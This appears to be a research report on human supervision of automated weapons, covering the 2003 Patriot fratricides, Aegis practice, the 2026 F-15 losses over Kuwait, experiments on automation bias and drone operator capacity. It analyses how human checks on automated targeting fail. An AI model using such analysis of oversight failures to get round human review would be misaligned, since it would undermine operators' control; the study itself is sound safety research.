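On 23 March a Patriot radar tracked a Royal Air Force Tornado, and the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. To the soldiers in the van, that meant their own radar was under attack. The rules let a battery defend itself without asking a higher headquarters. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the soldiers had less than ten seconds to decide. The battery fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

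Bertuccelli's slides give the officer 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, see where the missile is likely to land and identify it. For an unknown aircraft, an operator can send an electronic query, call up the track's flight history or consult an early-warning aircraft. With only ten seconds, a crew might manage one of those checks, if it had a reason to doubt the label.

The Army had given this crew almost no cause to doubt Patriot's label. A series of operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and Hawley found that information about it did not reach operators' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could. This was a fairly clear example of what Reason calls a latent condition, because the people who knew about the weakness were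 not the ones who had to act on the label.

Accounts differ on whether a soldier approved the shots. Bertuccelli thought both shootdowns had happened in automatic mode. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Hawley writes that the batteries were in automatic mode when the F/A-18 was shot down, so if he and CSET are both right, a person confirmed the shot at the Tornado. That person would have been in the loop and made an error of commission. If the Tornado was also shot down in automatic mode, the crew was on the loop and failed to veto the shot. The crew would have had the same label and the same few seconds in either mode, which suggests that the mode mattered less than what they knew about the computer.

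Two days later, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, as SpaceNews reported, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. According to CSET, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. The incident does not count among the Patriot's fratricides because the battery launched nothing, and the final error was the pilot's. But it shows how little the pilots and battery crews knew about each other.

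### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computer in automatic mode. The computer could still track and classify objects, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. The effect of returning it to ready depended on the computer's mode.

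| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. To prepare for an engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." His batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush.

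The PAC-3, the newest Patriot missile at the time, uses its own seeker to find its target near the end of its flight and destroys the target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile for this interceptor to hit, and it found and hit a Navy F/A-18 instead. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

His earlier report instead describes Patriot misclassifying the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The difference affects the remedy. If the computer mislabelled a real aircraft, better equipment for telling friend from foe might have saved the pilot. If the track was false, there was no transponder to reply to a query, and somebody would have had to doubt that the missile existed. Hawley's later account is probably the better guide, because it is more detailed and explains why an aircraft that nobody had targeted was hit.

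Psychologists call the director's error a mode error, an action that is right in one setting of a machine but wrong in another. It was a mistake rather than a slip, because he gave the order he meant to give. The standby rule had made the error possible. Commanders introduced the rule as a safeguard, and it did hold back launches while it was in force, but it also meant that a routine order to prepare could trigger a launch. Perrow had warned that safety devices can add new interactions like this, and Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. That label may make them seem more inevitable than they were. A battalion could have avoided this interaction by switching its batteries to semi-automatic, or by requiring the director to state the mode in his order.

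### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were fratricides. Army officials found this 18 per cent fratricide rate unacceptable, and writers on the subject usually cite it.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate Patriot's underlying error rate precisely. If every engagement had carried the same independent risk, a 95 per cent confidence interval around two in eleven would run from about 2 per cent to 52 per cent. That assumption does not hold, because crews shared the same software and much the same training, and commanders changed the launch procedure between the two fratricides. There is also no comparison group, since nobody knows how many friendly aircraft or real missiles the crews would have hit in semi-automatic mode.

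Patriot looks far safer when the aircraft it shot down are compared with the total number of coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary of its classified report in 2005. According to SpaceNews, it counted about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft over 30 days and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is roughly one aircraft lost to Patriot for every 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights would never have come near a battery.

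The sortie count explains why even a very accurate computer could mislead a crew. If Patriot had classified every sortie and mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. An operator who had heard that the computer was right 99.99 per cent of the time would not have expected that. The real error rate is unknown, and Patriot had to distinguish aircraft from more than one kind of missile. But whenever threats are rare and friendly aircraft are common, a warning is less reliable than the computer's general accuracy suggests.

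The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, thought it had probably saved hundreds of lives, and worried that the Pentagon would respond to the fratricides by slowing future operations. His estimate is hard to check, but the concern behind it is fair, because a count of the people Patriot killed by mistake leaves out anyone it protected.

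### Whether to reprimand the tactical director

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board found that they had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was.

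To abort, the director would have had to realise that a missile had left, conclude that the track prompting the launch was false, and get an order to the battery before the missile arrived. The first step was hard for a man who did not think he had ordered a launch. However, Hawley does not describe the board's evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was plain at the time or only afterwards. He is more persuasive about the events before the launch. The crews did what the Army had taught them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system, and the director was working with an improvised safety rule. Reprimanding him for the missed abort meant treating the last few seconds as the failure. A reprimand for not knowing what mode his batteries were in would have been easier to defend, because knowing that is a basic part of a supervisor's job, but it would have raised the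 question of who had trained him.

The board and Hawley agreed on most other points. The board criticised the Army's "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and its reliance on rote drills, and said Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. When the officer who led the inquiry asked for his opinion, Hawley replied that the research supported the board's conclusions. They disagreed about how much responsibility one officer should bear for an organisation's failure.

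The Defense Science Board spread responsibility more widely still. It found that Patriot's operation was largely autonomous and that operators had learned to trust the software, and it wanted them to have more control. It also found that the equipment that identifies coalition aircraft as friendly had "performed very poorly", and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a problem seen in many training exercises. Data links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". More human control would not have solved the problem of isolation, because a soldier with no outside information has little basis for questioning how the computer has labelled an aircraft.

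### Trust, training and turnover

Hawley's own inquiry began in 2004 with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre. Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The vigilance decrement makes that difficult for anyone. Vane also complained of operators' absolute trust in automation, and Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn investigating where that trust came from.

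They traced it mostly to the Army. After 1991, Patriot units had a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Developers had left operators the tasks that remained after automation, as Bainbridge described, without checking whether people could do them. Hawley describes the result as automation bias among the crews. That label is doubtful for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had less than ten seconds to look for contrary information. The soldiers' trust was still misplaced, and they had learned it from their instructors and commanders.

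US Patriot operators received little training for such a complicated job. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) estimated from conversations with experts that a US officer with no knowledge of Patriot could qualify to run an engagement in about eight months. An enlisted assistant took about nine, and more than half of the assistant's 19-week course dealt with maintenance. Israel took at least 31 months to qualify an officer for the same job, tested its operators regularly, and removed those who failed from alert duty. American air traffic controllers who guide aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months before they could work alone.

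These comparisons suggest that the US Army was asking a lot of beginners, but they don't show that another two years would have saved either aircraft. The Israeli total includes time spent serving in a unit, and Hawley and colleagues give no record of Israeli errors to compare with the American ones. They caution that neither organisation necessarily had the right answer. The content of the crews' training may have mattered as much as its length. Drills taught them to carry out procedures in order, but in 2003 they needed to notice that something did not make sense.

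Soldiers who became good at the job seldom stayed in it. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley attributes high turnover in Patriot units partly to two wars and partly to the Army's normal practice of moving people between posts. Inexperienced soldiers often held key positions in the battery van and at battalion headquarters. Reaching even a middling standard takes several years of full-time work, so the personnel system could undo the benefits of training, however good the courses were.

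Hawley had anticipated much of this. In 1992 he wrote the first, unpublished version of the primer that he and his colleagues issued in 2005, and urged developers and trainers to be cautious about automatic mode. By his account he "got nowhere". In 2004 a senior warrant officer from the investigating team, who had the old paper on his desk, told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This account is Hawley's own, and a general warning about automation could fit many accidents. He claims only that researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make, not when or how often. The Army's operational tests had found misclassified tracks before the war, which makes his claim more credible.

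Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A supervisor who cannot tell a good engagement from a bad one has no sound basis for refusing one, so the computer's choice stands even if the crew is formally on the loop or in it. For about 20 years American policy had required "positive human control" of air and missile defences. Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that officials sometimes took it to mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

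By 2017 he had grown more pessimistic. He thought the job asked too much of people, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for it would mean. If the job is unreasonable, the better training he called for can only help so much. He did not conclude that the Army should give up automation, because he thought operators who intervene too much can also do harm during a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He still wanted crews to learn through experience to trust the computer as much as its reliability warranted.

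### What the Army changed

The most drastic change came during the war. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order effectively ended Patriot's part in the war. Patriot crews did not fire again, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction prevented further fratricides, but nobody learned how much harm it would have done in a heavier attack. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

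Engineers later replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. This removed the ambiguity that had misled the tactical director, because readying a launcher no longer meant firing it. The Army had also accepted that two people in a van were too few to run an engagement, so it tried out a larger command post similar to an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. Trainers began to teach crews how to question the computer's classification and added situations like those of 2003 to the exercises.

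When the Army tested new software designed to correct Patriot's wartime faults, Hawley's team again saw fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often. The official request to release the software mostly left out the human problems the test had revealed. Hawley also criticized his own profession. Specialists in human performance had assessed Patriot for 20 years, often with questionnaires about displays and controls, but had not warned about the operator's job turning into supervision.

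His team also showed that expert instructors could instead train crews by coaching them through carefully chosen problems. The results were good, and units were able to buy the extra equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its training around the method. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still too short and crews still moved on too soon. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Army had done the easier part by making it harder for the computer to fire without consent, but that consent is a safeguard only if the person giving it can recognise a bad target.

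### The same automation under Navy rules

The Navy's Aegis system is very similar to Patriot, but the Navy operates it differently. CSET found that both systems can identify targets automatically, recommend them for a person to engage, or fire unless somebody intervenes. In its guidance and training, the Army favoured the computer's judgement, while the Navy favoured the crew's. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned sailors that the device that identifies friendly aircraft might not be working and advised them to have as many aircraft as possible look at the contact.

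The same passage gives different advice for emergencies. If time is short and no correct reply comes back, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy". So a crew could doubt its equipment, as the Navy wished, and still fire on a friendly aircraft. Doubting the computer protects people only if the crew holds fire when unsure, and holding fire is dangerous when the contact is a missile.

The Navy had also done more to learn from its first disaster. According to Hawley and colleagues, it spent more than ten years after the Vincennes researching training. It concluded that Aegis operators needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. The Army's board found much the same gaps in the training of Patriot crews in 2003. Even so, the Navy sent the Gettysburg, the ship involved in the 2024 shootdown, to war with little practice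 alongside the group it was defending.

CSET concludes that neither approach removes the risk. The evidence does not support a stronger conclusion, because it consists of a handful of accidents, with no count of how often each service used each mode. A cruiser also has a much larger crew than a Patriot van. The comparison is better evidence that the amount of human control depends on the organisation as well as the hardware, since the two services gave people quite different roles even though their automation was much the same.

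### The F-15s over Kuwait

Friendly air defences have hit American aircraft again in the 2026 war with Iran, but it is too early to draw lessons about automation. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, and all six crew ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The phrase suggests ground batteries, but it could also cover fighters.

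Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Unnamed sources also told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15s. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes that claim as uncorroborated. Iranian pilots told a similar story on state television, saying that their raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in taking credit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause.

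If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the shootdown was a fighter pilot's misidentification and has little to do with how a Patriot crew supervises a computer. If a ground battery was responsible, investigators would need to establish what mode it was in and how long its crew had to object. The F-16 lost over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December is no better a guide to ground batteries, because US Central Command blames another aircraft. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet before its pilot ejected.

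## Experiments on whether people correct a machine that is wrong

Accident investigators mostly see the cases in which nobody corrected the machine, so they can't say how often people do correct it. Experimenters can find out by deliberately giving many people wrong advice and counting how many accept it. Few have tested soldiers this way, and the results seem to conflict. Students and members of the public usually gave in to a robot that answered at random, while Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted intelligence officers. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things.

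### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After receiving a robot's answer, the participant chose again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from drone strikes. They also told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so withdrawing could lead to deaths too.

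The robot's opinions were not based on the photographs. It disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right, and participants did not learn during the game which answers were correct. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the final decision belonged to the participant.

| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
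| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell only in the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, the students nearly always kept their answers, so they were probably right about 63 per cent of the time over the whole game. They did better than the robot, which was right half the time, but listening to it made them less accurate than they would have been alone.

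The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a projection on the wall as often as to a life-sized robot in the room, and online participants deferred in 65.1 per cent of cases even to a plain device that displayed its answer in a text box. People deferred more if they thought the robot was intelligent, and if they were unsure of themselves. Students who kept their answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it.

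Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is only partly fair. Participants could not look at the photograph again, and it is sensible for someone who half-remembers a symbol and is close to guessing to defer to a partner that seems competent. The only clue that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed. A perfect robot would have contradicted the average student in three or four rounds out of 12, and this one did so in six. Few people would notice the difference, particularly if they didn't know their own score. The experiment is good evidence of how people behave when they are unsure and cannot check, but weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, which requires contrary information to be available.

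The researchers also did not test the same random advice from a human partner, so it is unclear how much participants deferred because the advice came from a machine. They acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats. Participants were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

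### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how well about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants first completed five practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right. They then had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

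Horowitz and Kahn found, as they had expected, that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. They estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make them more dependent on it than no introduction.

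The curve has weaknesses, though. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so 25 per cent is not an error rate. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on it correctly. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct rounds out of five when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

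*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, and the civilians 52 per cent. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

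The 8.3 per cent leaves out cadets who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI make the same mistake, because they let the error through without switching. It therefore doesn't show that cadets catch more than 90 per cent of a machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups. But their total appears to include every easy round with an AI adviser, so the 45 per cent probably includes many trials in which people were already right and had nothing to change.

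The groups differed most clearly in how they treated information about the adviser. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. The cadets' behavior is close to what Hawley and colleagues wanted from Patriot crews, which was trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain this difference, since West Point teaches all its students about AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were more likely than the civilians to be men and to study technical subjects, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar.

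### Soldiers who preferred a human source

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran the largest of these experiments on military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a targeting program that a military uses. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants considered proposed strikes based on information from either human intelligence officers or the software.

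*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the assumption that people rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence.

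This result is a fair challenge to the view that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But the experiment compared two sources of information, and the reported results do not separate sound recommendations from faulty ones. An officer could trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of the software's mistakes. It is also hard to say whether the extra detail helped, because it made people more willing to rely on the software, which is an improvement only if the proposed strikes were sound. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, and a hypothetical strike cannot reproduce the conditions of a night shift with a backlog of targets.

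Distrusting a machine too much can also kill people, and Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example. They overstate the case by saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew would still have done better to believe the system's altitude readings.

People's stated trust in a machine may not match how they respond to its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 cadets moved towards it. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended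 protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 moved again.

Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet as a group they shifted their answers as much after the robot's advice as after the human's. Because there was no correct answer, the experiment measured how easily advice swayed people, not whether they caught errors. It also lacked a group that answered three times without advice, and repeated questioning alone may have changed some cadets' minds.

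### Expertise, delay and explanations

Experts correct a wrong machine more often than beginners do, but it still misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

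These doctors had the evidence in front of them, which makes this a clearer case of automation bias than the robot game. Human review still helped. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have got all 12 of those images wrong, but the most experienced readers got nearly half of them right. A weapons crew might do worse, because a radar track usually contains less information than a mammogram and disappears sooner.

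One promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, those who judged first were less likely to be misled. However, Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. A first judgement seems to protect people only when they have good evidence for it. It also takes time. An analyst reviewing tomorrow's targets may have enough, but a Patriot crew with ten seconds does not.

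A compulsory delay might help in a similar way. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, but did not test either in their drone game. Extra time alone may not be enough, because the evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, reports that some studies have found that people under time pressure depend more on automation, and others that they depend on it less.

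*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. An explanation that only makes a recommendation sound reasonable gives reviewers nothing to test. They need details they can compare with another source, such as the time of a photograph or the place where a phone last connected.

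Other experiments suggest that reviewers' attitudes and alertness also matter. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a task involving real and synthetic faces. The research team included a researcher from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* says that AI may mislead people more easily if they already think well of it.

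Fatigue makes a reviewer's confidence less informative. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on spotting underwater threats, people relied fairly sensibly on an automatic aid, but it did not improve their detection when they were alert. Fatigue did not reduce their detection with the aid, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. A supervisor may therefore learn very little by asking a tired operator how sure they are.

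Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and deliberately slow down some approvals. They write about AI agents in offices and software companies, where people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to them. Their recommendations are plausible for military staff who work on targeting too, but they are based on earlier research rather than a trial of all the measures together.

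### How many errors survive review

A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that tests must also count how often people leave correct output alone. In a hypothetical example, a program recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the wrong targets and rejects 5 per cent of the valid ones would reject 30 wrong targets and 45 valid ones.

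| Review (all figures invented) | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Catches no errors | 100 | 45 | 10.5% |

The first reviewer prevents 30 wrongful strikes but approves the other 70. She rejects 75 recommendations, 45 of which are valid, so she is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where she overrules the program. A commander who audits only her rejections might tell her to trust the program more, which would increase the number of wrongful strikes.

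The catch rate can fall to zero if the reviewer and the program rely on the same faulty data. Suppose the program lists a building as a barracks because a database does, and the reviewer checks the listing against that database. The two will match, as can happen with an outdated database like the one behind the strike on Minab, in Iran. More time, better training and greater suspicion will help her only if they lead her to a different source. If she still rejects some valid targets for other reasons, the approved list will be slightly worse than if nobody had reviewed it.

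Adding a second reviewer raises the same problem. If each independently catches 30 per cent of errors and either can block a strike, 49 wrong targets get through instead of 70, but the number of valid targets lost rises from 45 to about 88. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's mistakes, as some of the Vincennes's crew may have repeated a colleague's, all 70 still get through.

How accurate a reviewer must be depends on the harm each kind of error can do. Rejecting a valid building may only delay a strike by a day, while approving a wrong one may kill a family. In air defence, an operator who rejects a valid target may let a missile hit a city. In some tasks, a person should not correct the machine at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off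 the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a launch repeats the same problem under known conditions, which is seldom true of identifying a target.

### Whether civilians can stand in for trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Their later study with Samotin undermines that argument, since the cadets were much better at the task than the public and followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets are not a perfect substitute for crews either, because they were students in their early twenties who spent about 12 minutes on a survey for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course.

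A trained crew would probably recognise more errors than either group, because it knows how real aircraft behave. But training can also teach people to defer to the machine, as it did in Patriot units. Crews get used to a machine that is usually right, whereas the advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. Lyell and Coiera found, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen months of correct labels might therefore miss errors that a participant in a short experiment would catch.

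Civilian experiments can show which conditions make people more or less likely to defer to a machine, but not how often a particular crew would catch a particular weapon's errors. They are least informative about humans on the loop, because participants in the robot and aircraft experiments had to confirm or change an answer, much as someone who approves each attack does. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission. A proper test of a veto would let the software act by itself and measure how often people stopped a wrong attack after hours in which nothing had needed stopping.

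## Drones that outnumber their operators or lose contact with them

An operator who can recognise every wrong target must still check the weapon in time and be able to stop it. Drones make this harder because one person may be in charge of so many that several need attention at once, and a drone's radio link may fail just before it strikes. Training and better displays can reduce overload, but they can't help an operator stop a drone after losing contact with it.

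### Dividing one person's attention

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can handle. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give an equation for operators of several robots that calculates it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before it performs unacceptably, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy.

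Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its operator's time. In those 90 seconds the operator can deal with three other drones and return to the first just as it needs her again. Her fan-out, the number of drones she can control at once, is 90 ÷ 30 + 1, or 4.

Four drones would keep this operator busy all the time, and three would keep her busy for 75 per cent of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, she should control only two.

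Cummings and Mitchell's main objection to the formula is that it leaves out waiting time. A drone may have to wait for help because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add this wait to the interaction time. If each drone waits 15 seconds for its 30 seconds of attention, fan-out becomes 90 ÷ 45 + 1, or 3. They present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a particular person could manage.

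In an experiment to measure how much waiting occurs, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were serving or trainee officers, though none had flown drones operationally. Each used one of four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Including the measured waits reduced the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one, occurred because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention. Operators with a veto also lost track of their drones, and their predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent. People who received suggestions for avoiding busy periods later in the mission did badly, because they became absorbed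 in improving the schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The more useful finding is that drones waited mainly because operators lost track of them, which means that faster controls would remove only a small part of the delay.

The formula treats waiting as a loss of performance, but with weapons the effect of waiting depends on what they do when nobody attends to them. With a human in the loop, a drone needs approval to attack, so it can circle until the operator is free but may miss its target. With a human on the loop, a drone attacks unless the operator vetoes it, even if the operator has not had time to check the target. Suppose three such drones begin a 30-second veto period at the same moment, and checking a target takes 20 seconds. The operator checks one target properly, has ten seconds for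 another, and never looks at the last. Drones that set out together also tend to arrive together, so an average neglect time of 90 seconds is a poor guide to the operator's workload in the busiest minute.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger groups in a programme called OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes mainly from the programme's last field exercise, at an army training town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two people took turns commanding a swarm of small aerial drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset. On the main days there were 81 to 93 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones.

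Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds. Only about 3 per cent of 12,181 estimates counted as overload. That is impressive for people working 13-hour days in the cold, but both commanders had helped to build the system and had been on the project for four years. The headset had no room for an eye tracker, so for the visual part of the workload Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They acknowledge this as a clear limitation, and it matters a good deal because watching was most of the job.

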